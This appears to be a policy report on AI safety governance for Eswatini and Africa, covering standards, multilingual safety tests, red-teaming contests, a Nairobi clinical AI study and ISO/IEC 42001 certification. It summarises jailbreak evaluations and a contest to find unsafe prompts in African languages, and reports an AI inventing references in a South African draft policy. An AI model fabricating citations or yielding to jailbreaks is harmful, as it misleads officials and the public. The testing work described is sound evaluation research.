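The African Union's Executive Council adopted a strategy for the whole continent in Accra in July 2024. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has 15 areas of action, and the eleventh is the adoption of technical standards for the safety and security of AI. Three of its other proposals bear directly on the centre:

- a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, to analyse risks to the digital world, politics, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure
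- independent national institutions that oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and give people redress
- public registers of the AI systems in use in each country, with instructions on how to complain.

The first proposal sounds like the Mbabane centre but has a different purpose. The African Union wants analysts who study threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation, while the Mbabane partners want to assess products and organisations. Kizito's report of the launch mentions no African Union role.

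The second proposal goes well beyond what the partners have announced. An institution needs legal powers to enforce standards and provide redress, which a voluntary certificate does not provide. If Eswatini followed the strategy in full, it would need both a regulator and a certification body, and the Authority would have to decide whether to take on either role.

The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. The first two years are for developing national strategies and governance frameworks, raising funds and naming centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. Most of the work falls to member states, which differ greatly in electricity supply, internet access and skills, so a country can endorse the strategy and then do very little to carry it out.

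### The common standards view

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, expressed the hope behind this view in Geneva in July 2026. According to *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026), he argued that safety will travel with the technology if countries align how they test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility. A hospital in Eswatini could then rely on a test done in Nairobi or Seoul.

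The economic part of the case comes from trade in ordinary goods. The African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO) is the intergovernmental body that harmonises standards across the continent. In July 2025, its secretary-general, Hermogene Nsengimana, led a training session that the Authority organised in Mbabane. Owolabi (2025) reported in *ARSO unpacks AfCFTA trade tools* that the session dealt with how harmonised standards could increase trade under the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), an agreement to reduce barriers between African economies. The speakers explained the agreement's rules on standards and conformity checks, and presented evaluations of testing and calibration laboratories across Africa.

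Suppose a company in Matsapha sells fruit juice in five countries. Lower tariffs help it only a little if each country has its own juice standard and requires its own laboratory test. If all five adopt one standard and accept one test, the company saves four sets of fees and several months. A Nairobi company that sells medical software across the continent would benefit from shared standards in the same way.

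Owolabi's article does not mention AI, so the software company example extends ARSO's case to AI. This extension has a weakness, because a shared AI test saves money only to the extent that its results hold across borders. Juice that is safe in Mbabane is also safe in Lusaka, but software that interprets patients correctly in one city may misinterpret them in the other.

In *The role of standards in Africa's AI strategy*, an article for the British initiative AI Standards Hub, Serwano expects international AI standards to bring four benefits: easier cooperation among Africa's 54 countries, more trust in AI, stronger African start-ups, and more ethical development. Serwano adds that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 can accommodate different values, so African countries could adopt them without giving up their own. This is true of ISO/IEC 42001, largely because it lets each organisation decide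 how much risk is acceptable.

Serwano is an AI consulting manager at BSI, the British standards body, which sells standards and certification. The article gives no figures for any of the four benefits. The benefits it describes for trade and cooperation are still plausible, because standards for goods are known to work the same way. The claim about ethics needs more support, because careless companies have the same freedom as careful ones.

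The argument for pooling experts is stronger for AI than for juice, because a country as small as Eswatini will struggle to employ specialists in medical imaging, credit scoring and speech recognition all at once. In its strategy, the African Union similarly recommends economies of scale in skills, research and computing.

The best case for the common standards view is therefore:

1. A small country cannot write its own standards for every kind of AI, or employ enough specialists to test them all.
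2. A company that must prove the same thing separately in each African country will sell in only a few of them.
3. International standards already exist, along with a system for recognising certificates across borders.
4. So a small country should adopt the common standards, share experts and laboratories, and seek certificates that others will accept.

On this view, the Mbabane centre should teach and apply international standards, send difficult technical work to partners, and avoid creating a certificate that nobody outside Eswatini recognises.

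### Proposals for an African AI safety institute

Supporters of local assessment and supporters of common standards can both favour a regional institute, because it would be African and would spare each country the cost of having its own.

An AI safety institute is usually a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain, the United States and several other countries set them up after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. When Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025, Kenya was the only African member of the international network of such institutes, and Africa had no dedicated research and policy centre on AI safety. They proposed one that would test models developed in Africa, help regulators, and obtain enough computing power to evaluate the world's most advanced systems.

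*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) recommended something smaller, at least to begin with: a temporary working group under the Africa AI Council. A working group cannot test anything, but it could start work within months, whereas an institute needs a host country, a budget and staff. Wiaterek and Abungu also co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, so they presumably see the two proposals as compatible.

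Two political proposals are larger. Participants at a forum in Lomé, the capital of Togo, discussed a continental authority for AI. TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority* reported growing support for it, along with fear that it would come too late. In September 2026, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed that BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*). Eswatini is not a member of BRICS, so it might be able to use the mechanism's findings but would have no vote on what it examined.

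The Cape Town hub was the most advanced of these plans in late 2026, and it is a university programme without official powers. The African Union is scheduled to name its centres of excellence before the end of 2026. At the Mbabane summit in July 2027, the partners could offer their centre as part of a regional arrangement before every government starts its own.

### The sceptical view

In February 2026, Ghana's revenue authority began using an AI system called Publican at Tema, a large port near Accra. The software compares import declarations with world prices and flags suspicious declarations. Customs revenue rose within weeks from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis. But traders could not find out how the system had valued their goods, and every dispute went to an office in Accra that heard cases twice a week, so an importer flagged on a Monday waited until Thursday for a hearing. In April,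 freight forwarders called a strike over the lack of a working appeals process.

In *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (allAfrica, 2026, reprinted from African Arguments), Priscilla Asantewaa Boateng argues that African governments have written strategies for adopting AI without deciding who must act when it causes harm, how fast, and what the injured person is entitled to know. A country can have a strategy, a council and a set of principles and still leave an importer with no one to contact. Whitehead makes a similar complaint in *When Governance Architecture Is Not Governance* (2026), that the governance beneath the continent's enthusiasm for AI is not real.

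South Africa provided a more embarrassing example in April 2026. Its communications department published a draft national AI policy, and journalists soon discovered that some of its academic references did not exist. Officials had used AI to help write the policy, and the AI had invented them. The government withdrew the draft. Moloto attributes the affair to dependence on borrowed technology, but it supports the sceptics at least as well, because no one in the department had checked the AI's output before publishing the draft.

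Laws can fail in the same way. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws but say enforcement remains a problem.

Boateng does not think the failure is unique to Africa. Several EU countries have also struggled to create the institutions that the AI Act requires. She contrasts them with Singapore, where the government quickly published a framework for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Singapore is an odd example, because publishing a framework quickly does not show that anybody follows it. The Tema case is much better evidence, because it shows what happened to people who needed a remedy.

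Even in the Tema case, defenders of standards can fairly argue that the revenue authority might have noticed the missing appeals process before any importer did if it had properly done the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Sceptics will answer that it is difficult to ensure the assessment is done properly, and that a certificate does not give an importer the right to a hearing.

#### Who writes the standards

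Scholars have raised a separate objection about who controls the bodies that write standards. In their 2011 book *The New Global Rulers*, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli described ISO and the IEC as private rule-makers whose technical decisions create winners and losers. Companies supply many of the experts because they can afford to pay people to sit on committees for years. Büthe and Mattli argued that influence goes to countries whose national systems give firms early information and let them present a common position. Those that learn about a proposal late have to accept what others decided.

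They were mainly comparing America with Europe, but poorer countries, especially those like Eswatini that are not full members of ISO, are at a greater disadvantage. The African Union says Africans have little influence in international discussions of AI because most meetings take place in rich countries, travel is expensive, governments often do not hear about events in time, and many experts have emigrated. The same obstacles would keep a small standards body out of ISO's AI committee.

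This objection implies that the centre would be teaching Africans to meet requirements that mostly non-Africans chose, which fits awkwardly with Kamara's talk of sovereignty. It does not show that ISO/IEC 42001 is a bad standard, since small countries often benefit from using standards they had no part in writing, such as those for electrical plugs.

The sceptical argument comes to this:

1. A management system certificate is evidence about an organisation's procedures, and says little about how its AI treats people.
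2. People are safe only if someone finds the harm, has the power to stop it, and must answer to those affected.
3. Companies help to write the standards and pay the auditors, so neither is likely to ask too much of them.
4. So certificates without direct testing, law and enforcement will do little for safety, and may do harm by reassuring the public.

These are general arguments about governance and standards. Boateng wrote almost five months before the launch in Mbabane, and Büthe and Mattli wrote 15 years before it. Applied to the centre, their arguments are a warning about what it could become, and the partners have already accepted part of that warning by attaching conditions to certification.

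### Where the three views agree and divide

The sources agree more than the argument over sovereignty suggests. Serwano, writing for a British audience of standards specialists, accepts that outsiders still shape much of Africa's AI in ways that do not suit the continent's development. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) argues that global governance needs stronger regional and national responses alongside it. Segun and colleagues want common standards as well as African tests, and Boateng wants institutions that can audit. Nobody in this literature recommends that Eswatini ignore international standards or leave all assessment to foreigners.

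All of them also want more trained Africans, so the centre's training programme is the least controversial part of its plans. They disagree about what those people should do, and the disagreements concern four questions. No single author answers all four, so the table gives the answers that follow from each view.

| Question | Local assessment view | Common standards view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
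| Does AI need separate testing in African languages and conditions? | Yes, and Africans should design and run the tests | Sometimes, as an addition to a shared test | Yes, but someone must be obliged to act on the results |
| Do certificates change what organisations do? | They can, if the assessors know local conditions | Yes, because customers and investors reward good procedures | Rarely, because it is easier to improve the paperwork |
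| Can the assessor be independent? | Yes, if it does not rely on foreign companies and governments | Yes, if it follows the international rules on impartiality | Not easily, while clients pay it and ministers direct it |
| Where will the capacity come from? | Africa should build its own, even if this is slow | Countries should share experts, laboratories and recognition | Regulators and complaints offices should come before certificates |

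The argument over testing depends partly on how much a system's performance changes from place to place, which researchers can measure. Orembo raises a harder problem, which is that Guterres's hope for shared tests assumes countries agree on what safety is, and she doubts that they do. If one government worries most about AI helping people build weapons and another about false rumours in local languages before an election, a test designed for the first may be accurate but of little use to the second.

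The effect of certificates is difficult to establish because careful companies are more likely to seek them. A lender that already counts its wrongful refusals, for example, will be less afraid of an audit. If certified lenders treat borrowers better, certification may have improved them, or they may already have treated borrowers better before they were certified.

"Independence" in this debate can mean freedom from foreign influence or freedom from those with a stake in an assessment's result, and the centre could achieve one without the other. An assessor with only African staff and funding would have the first kind, but it might still hesitate to fail a system that its own minister had bought or a client that it had advised the year before. A foreign assessor might find it easier to fail either one, but might know much less about the people the system affects.

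The capacity the centre needs depends largely on what it chooses to examine. Evaluating the most advanced foreign models would require computing power that few African institutions have. The centre could use an ordinary computer to check whether a lender's model treats farmers fairly, but it would need access to the model, reliable local loan records and an analyst who stays in the job.

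## Does AI need separate testing in African languages and conditions?

The partners in Mbabane want a laboratory because they think an AI system can do well in tests abroad and still fail people in Eswatini. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 mostly support this view. AI models tend to be less capable and somewhat less safe in African languages than in English, and some of their mistakes have more to do with local conditions than with language. But newer models have narrowed the gap in ability, and there seems to be no published safety test in siSwati, Eswatini's main language.

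### The international test that included Kiswahili

In 2025, AI safety institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and several other places jointly tested two AI models in ten languages, including Kiswahili (Swahili), which is spoken across East Africa. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report on the test in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

The institutes began with 699 English prompts (questions or instructions for a model) about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means trying to get a model to ignore its safety rules. People and software translated the prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore's institute then ran the prompts on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download. A third model classified each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Human reviewers also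 judged the answers, and their verdict replaced the model's where the two differed.

The report calls the tested models A and B, without revealing which is which. On average, 85.1 per cent of A's answers and 73.7 per cent of B's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but their results in all of them were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. In one category, privacy, they did worse in English than in the other languages.

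The two models' Kiswahili scores differed by up to 31 points in some categories, so a buyer in Nairobi might gain more by choosing the right model than by switching from Kiswahili to English. At least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the Kiswahili jailbreaking prompts. The same happened in Japanese and Korean, so this weakness is not unique to African languages. The Kenyan reviewers also saw answers that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question, or refused a request after partly fulfilling it.

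Vij and colleagues treat these results only as indications, because they did a single run per language and had few reviewers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test, in which researchers put 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and eight in Swahili, or 10.7 per cent. Chance would rarely produce a difference like that, but eight answers are too few to measure it precisely, and software did both the translating and the grading.

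The institutes ran another joint test in July 2025, this time of AI agents. Kenya's institute contributed Kiswahili tasks, which *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as simulations of real risks. Some simulated users were malicious, and others innocently gave ambiguous or risky instructions. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) praises this work but warns against overinterpreting it. Someone who hears that a national institute has tested Kiswahili might conclude that AI is safe in Kiswahili, but the agent tasks did not cover harmful content or jailbreaking.

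### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The best-known benchmark of African languages is AfroBench, from 2025, which covers 64 languages and 15 tasks, according to *AfriqueLLM* (2026). It measures ability, such as whether a model can translate a sentence or solve a mathematical problem, and does not measure safety. A shorter version, AfroBench-Lite, has seven tasks in 14 African languages. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, give results for several models, including these four:

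| Model | English score | Average score in 14 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

Gemma 2 is one of the models from the joint test. Its successor, Gemma 3, is no larger, but its gap between English and African languages is more than a quarter smaller. The two commercial models have even smaller gaps, though the table probably understates them. GPT-4.1 scored only 73.9 on English reading comprehension, while the much smaller Gemma 2 scored 93.4, which suggests that GPT-4.1 lost marks for the form of its answers. A low English score makes the gap look smaller than it is, so the rise in the African average, from 43.5 to 67.0, is better evidence of progress.

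All four models were old by late 2026, and tests of their successors had mixed results. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) compares models at translating scientific writing. Between Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 3.1, the score for translation into isiZulu rose from 52.0 to 62.9, but the score for Yorùbá, a Nigerian language, rose only from 18.9 to 20.0. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests how much of a text's meaning survives when a model translates it through several languages and back. On a group of African and South American languages, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next-best model 43.7. So one leading model could cope with these languages, but a buyer who chose another would have had a much worse translator.

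*NaijaFacts* (2026), a benchmark published in November, separates knowledge of a place from knowledge of a language by testing facts about Nigeria in English and four Nigerian languages. GPT-5.6 scored 28 in English and between 22 and 31 in the other four, so the language made little difference. The model lacked knowledge about Nigeria, which better translation would not fix. A test that only compared languages would find almost no gap and miss this problem.

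Progress on safety is harder to judge, because the comparisons of Kiswahili with English above used models from 2024. A model that understands a language better should also be better at recognising a dangerous request in it, so the safety gap has probably narrowed too, but it would be unwise to rely on that without a test.

### The African Trust and Safety LLM Challenge

In March and April 2026, people competed to find prompts that made AI models behave unsafely in African languages. GSMA, which represents mobile phone companies, organised the contest with Zindi, an African platform for data science competitions. According to Citizen Digital's *GSMA and Zindi launch African AI Safety Challenge to shape global standards* (2026), the contest covered models trained or used in Africa, and the prizes totalled $5,000.

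The 320 participants submitted 42,329 prompts. Software removed duplicates, AI judges scored the rest, and a prompt counted only if it caused the same failure again under controlled conditions, according to meganomaly (2026) in *Final Scores Are Live*, a post on Zindi's site. The 4,216 prompts that passed now form a public benchmark in 18 African languages and mixtures of languages. The largest risk categories are harmful instructions, illegal activity, misinformation and cybersecurity, according to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. Unsafe medical advice makes up 7.7 per cent.

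The contest showed that these failures exist and can be reproduced, but not how common they are. The organisers kept only the prompts that caused failures, so the benchmark does not provide an overall failure rate, and there was no matching contest in English for comparison. A laboratory could, however, run the prompts on a new model and count how many still cause failures.

### No safety result for siSwati

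Swahili accounts for a third of the contest's benchmark, and isiZulu, a close relative of siSwati, for 6.4 per cent. GSMA lists eight languages that make up 95 per cent of the benchmark. siSwati is not among them, so its share is at most about 5 per cent. The joint test and AfroBench-Lite did not include siSwati.

There are a few siSwati results of other kinds. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) includes reasoning scores for the language, under the name Swati. In *Siswati Part of Speech Tagger*, Matfunjwa tested a program that labels the words in a siSwati sentence as nouns, verbs and so on. Only 42 per cent of the words it labelled as nouns were nouns. If a basic tool makes this many mistakes, it would be rash to assume that an advanced one makes few.

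One reason for the neglect is a shortage of text. For *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) collected training text in South Africa's 11 official written languages, including siSwati. They found about 320 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of isiZulu, but siSwati had only 1.9 million, or 0.05 per cent of the total. None of the 21 sets of examples they gathered for teaching their model particular tasks was in siSwati. An isiZulu result is therefore the nearest available guide to siSwati, but probably an optimistic one.

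### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

The case for local testing involves conditions as well as language. At Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma rather than a doctor. Penda's AI Consult tool uses an OpenAI model to read the officer's notes and advise on diagnosis and treatment. Researchers have studied the tool at least three times.

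In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 patient records from July to September 2024. The tool's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of cases. It also contained a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 cases (7.8 per cent), and 67 of these influenced the officer's final notes. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed.

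Some of the tool's errors arose from local usage and conditions. It interpreted "FGC", which the officers use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Neither error involved an African language, and a test using tidy notes from a hospital at sea level would not have revealed either. Much of Eswatini is lower than Nairobi, so a tool adjusted for Kenya might need adjusting again for Eswatini.

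The second study was much larger and more encouraging. Penda and OpenAI compared nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) reported that officers who had the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu, wary of the attention the study received, warned against celebrating before the evidence was complete in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026).

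*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that followed. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, then enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 per cent in the group without it.

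These raw figures are slightly misleading, because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. The trial therefore did not show that patients did better, although officers with the tool did write better notes and treatment plans.

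The two studies from 2025 are compatible. Fewer errors by officers may not greatly reduce the number of patients who stay ill, because most patients in primary care recover anyway. A laboratory would have reported a clear success if it measured only errors, but no clear effect if it measured only recovery. Someone therefore has to decide which outcomes matter before the test begins. The trial tested an OpenAI model from May 2025 in one private chain of city clinics, so it is limited evidence about how a newer model would perform in a rural clinic in Eswatini.

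### How a laboratory would run a test

**Choosing the tasks.** The laboratory first decides who will use the system, what they will use it for, and what counts as a failure. For a clinic's assistant, nurses could supply the abbreviations and complaints they see every day. For a bank's chatbot, the fraud department would know the current scams. The laboratory should define failure in writing before it sees any answers, because otherwise it may be tempted to adjust the definition to suit them.

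Translation is a cheap way to get siSwati prompts, but it often goes wrong. When native speakers checked the machine-translated prompts for *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), they found a made-up Swahili word for "Sikh" instead of the real one, *Mkalasinga*. Even an accurate translation may be a poor test. Some prompts in the 2025 joint test came from a Japanese collection, so the Telugu version included a question about a man in Yokohama. Another prompt, about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, made no sense under Canadian law because the copyright had expired there. It is better to have siSwati speakers write prompts from scratch, about places and problems they know. The laboratory then has to match the English and siSwati sets for subject and difficulty. Otherwise, it might mistake the effect of harder questions for weaker performance in one language.

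AI judges grade answers quickly, but their reliability varies. In the joint test, they disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of Telugu ones. Disagreement exceeded 5 per cent in six languages. Kiswahili was not one of them, but it was among the three languages where the judges were least reliable in the later test of agents. A judge that works for one task may therefore fail at another in the same language. The judges' most common mistake in the joint test was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

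Native speakers also make mistakes when grading. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Each answer should have at least two graders who work separately and do not know which model wrote it or what the AI judge decided. A third person can settle disputes.

The laboratory should also report how far the graders agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose that two graders agree on 95 per cent of 400 answers and that each marks 44 as failures, or 11 per cent. That sounds excellent, but if they had marked 11 per cent at random, they would still have agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

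(0.95 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.75

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Twenty disputed answers is also a large number when the graders agreed on only 34 failures.

A model may answer the same question well on one run and badly on the next. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents in English and ten other languages. Claude Opus 4.7 did 14.0 points worse outside English when it had one attempt at each task, and 17.5 points worse when it had to succeed three times out of three. A laboratory that ran each prompt only once would miss some of this inconsistency.

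The laboratory should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, its instructions or the documents it retrieves. It should also keep some prompts secret, because a developer could train a model to answer the published ones.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, applies to all of this work. It requires a laboratory to be impartial, employ competent people, validate the methods it develops, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. The laboratory must also evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements and check its results, for instance by comparing them with those of another laboratory that tested the same thing. For siSwati, the laboratory might have to find a partner at a South African university, because few other laboratories could grade the answers.

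The standard contains no questions for a chatbot and no pass mark, and accreditation for siSwati health questions would not extend to loan decisions.

### An invented example: a health chatbot in siSwati

Suppose Eswatini's health ministry plans to offer a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and clinics in English and siSwati. The Authority's future laboratory tests it first. With nurses' help, the laboratory defines a failure as an answer that could lead someone to take the wrong medicine or delay urgent care. Its staff write 400 separate prompts in each language, and two native speakers grade every answer.

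The chatbot fails on 16 of the English prompts (4 per cent) and 44 of the siSwati ones (11 per cent). The gap is 7 points, but another 400 prompts would have given a slightly different figure. The laboratory therefore calculates a 95 per cent interval, using a method that would capture the true gap in about 95 of every 100 such tests. In percentage points, the sum is:

7 ± 1.96 × √(4 × 96 ÷ 400 + 11 × 89 ÷ 400) ≈ 7 ± 3.6

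The interval runs from about 3.4 to 10.6 points, well above zero, so the laboratory can tell the ministry that the chatbot is less safe in siSwati on questions of this kind.

With only 100 prompts in each language and the same failure rates, the interval would run from about −0.2 to 14.2. This includes zero, so the laboratory could not rule out that the two languages were equally safe. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts. Running the same 100 prompts four times would not be a substitute, because it would show how consistent the chatbot is but would not add any new situations.

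| Prompts per language | Failures in English | Failures in siSwati | Gap | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 44 | 7 points | 3.4 to 10.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 11 | 7 points | −0.2 to 14.2 |

The interval accounts only for chance in which prompts the laboratory wrote, not for careless grading or for prompts unlike the questions people ask. If the staff wrote mostly difficult questions, the true failure rate among ordinary users could be well below 11 per cent.

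The ministry delays the siSwati version, and the supplier improves the model. In a second test with 400 new prompts in each language, the English failure rate is still 4 per cent and the siSwati rate has fallen to 6 per cent. The improvement in siSwati is 5 points, with an interval of about 1 to 9, so it is probably real. The remaining gap is 2 points, with an interval of about −1 to 5. The laboratory can no longer show that the model is less safe in siSwati, but it has not shown that the model is equally safe in both languages. The test results cannot determine whether a 6 per cent failure rate is acceptable, so the ministry has to decide.

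### Could developers or foreign institutes run these tests?

A sceptic might ask why Eswatini needs its own laboratory for this. Developers can test a model before they release it, and foreign institutes have more computers and experience. Singapore's institute ran the 2025 joint test in all ten languages. SiSwati speakers would not be hard to find abroad, since about 1.7 million people in South Africa speak it at home, more than the population of Eswatini. OpenAI's work with Penda shows that a developer will sometimes take part in a careful local study.

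The best argument for separate testing is that developers and foreign institutes could have tested siSwati years ago, but apparently none has published a result. A developer has little commercial reason to spend money on so small a market, and a foreign institute serves its own government first. Countries that take part in testing can influence what is tested. In the joint tests, for example, Kenyan staff wrote the tasks on fraud and phishing.

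Africans can take part in AI evaluations without controlling them, however. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who designed 12 AI evaluations concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025, and who controlled the computers, money and access to models. They rated the African participants' independence as high in only two, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one by a South African university team. In both, Africans controlled the design and the resources. The researchers found no record that Kenya had run the models itself in the joint tests.

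This evidence has limits. The researchers count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so evaluators without their own resources could hardly score well. Canada, a rich country, had much the same role as Kenya, and the documents do not show whether either country chose that role. Joanna Wiaterek, the second author, also co-wrote two of the papers that call for African safety institutions. The practical point still holds, because an evaluator who depends on someone else's computers or free credits may be unable to repeat a test when the model changes.

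Accepting help from a developer does not necessarily bias a test's results. NileAGI, which tests AI models on Swahili school material, used free credits from the AI company Cohere. Two of the eight models it tested were Cohere's, and neither ranked in the top two on any measure. But a developer that dislikes a result can decline to renew the credits when they run out.

Eswatini could leave foreign institutes to test the most advanced models for dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as help with cyberattacks. The Authority could write the siSwati prompts, find the graders, and insist on the right to repeat the test and publish the result, even if a partner in Cape Town or Singapore ran the software. This is less than supporters of local assessment want, but it covers the part of the work that outsiders have neglected.

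The Authority would not need a partner to test small models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* describes a test in six languages that ran entirely on an ordinary Apple computer in about two hours. Preparing good prompts and reliable graders would take the Authority much longer.

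## Does certification change what organisations do?

A siSwati test shows how a chatbot behaves on the day, while certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to make the organisation behind the chatbot manage it well all year. There seems to be no published study that shows whether certification succeeds. Two older standards, for quality and environmental management, have a much longer record, which is fairly encouraging for organisations that follow their own procedures and poor for those that only want the certificate.

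### Who holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Few organisations have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, estimated fewer than 500 worldwide in early 2026. NovelVista, a training company, estimates about 350 by the middle of the year. Both figures are rough, and both firms profit from interest in the standard. ISMS.online also calls ISO/IEC 42001 the leading candidate for recognition under the EU AI Act, although the European Commission had asked for a different standard.

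Official counts of AI certificates began only with the 2025 edition of the ISO Survey, which covers accredited certificates. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement by Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, gives 1,611,729 valid certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and 739,390 for ISO 14001, the environmental one. Even if there were 500 AI certificates, there would be about 3,200 quality management certificates for each of them.

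The holders include some of the best-known companies in AI. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. African holders appear to be rare. Snode (2026), a cyber defence company in Pretoria, described itself as among the first in South Africa when it announced its certificate in July.

These certificates often cover only part of a business. The one AWS announced in November 2024 covered four services. Auditors returned a year later and had no findings, but customers cannot easily tell whether this means that AWS manages those services well or that the auditors did not look very hard.

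*Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that Suprema, which makes door-entry systems that recognise faces and fingerprints, had obtained a certificate for the AI in its readers and the software behind them. A ministry that bought these readers would not learn from the certificate how often they lock out its staff.

### Direct evidence of its effects

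*CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, mentions two studies of organisations that adopted ISO/IEC 42001, one in logistics (Mazzinghy et al., 2025) and one in clinical settings (Ranjbar et al., 2024). The studies reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. These gains benefit the organisation, but a hospital can gain its patients' trust without making its AI more accurate. The 2024 study came out within about a year of the standard, so it can only cover short-term effects.

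A few companies have described their own experience. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company in London, told Bologa that standards "gave us structure" for managing AI risk. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company, prepared to manage its AI assistant. Staff compared the new standard with their existing information security system to find what was missing. They also proposed channels for users to report quality or safety incidents, and regular interviews with users. These are real changes in what an organisation does, but the company was reporting on itself, and another company might have done the same without the standard.

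A proper outcome study would need a list of certified organisations, which is hard to get. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) describes an attempt to check certificates from public records. The international database of accredited certificates does not let users list them by certification body. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, publishes an open register. A search of more than 9,000 records found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, although the British standards body BSI had announced nine months earlier that UKAS had accredited it for that standard.

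Tesseract Academy sells checks of this kind, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. It also pointed out that certification bodies could sell certificates for about 19 months before ISO/IEC 42006 set specific rules for auditing AI management. A study that pooled early and late certificates would mix audits done under different rules.

### Why comparisons can mislead

*Accredia*, a July 2026 report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, gave the average revenue of certified Italian firms as €3.6 million, against €0.2 million for the rest. Large firms are more likely than small ones to have customers who ask for certificates, so this 18-fold difference cannot be attributed to certification alone.

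The same problem affects comparisons of safety, because careful firms are more likely to seek certificates. Researchers can reduce it by choosing similar firms for comparison and by measuring both groups before and after. Suppose that some lenders in southern Africa obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and others do not. These invented figures give the share of creditworthy applicants that each group wrongly refuses:

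| Lenders | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained a certificate | 9% | 7% | −2 points |
| Did not | 12% | 11% | −1 point |

A researcher who had only the second year's figures would credit certification with a 4-point advantage. But 3 points of it existed beforehand, and the other lenders improved too, perhaps because a supplier released a better model. The estimated effect of certification is the difference between the two changes:

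(7 − 9) − (11 − 12) = −1 point

Even this figure rests on the assumption that, without certification, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. If the certified lenders also hired better risk managers that year, the figure would include the managers' effect as well as any effect of certification.

### ISO 9001 and company survival

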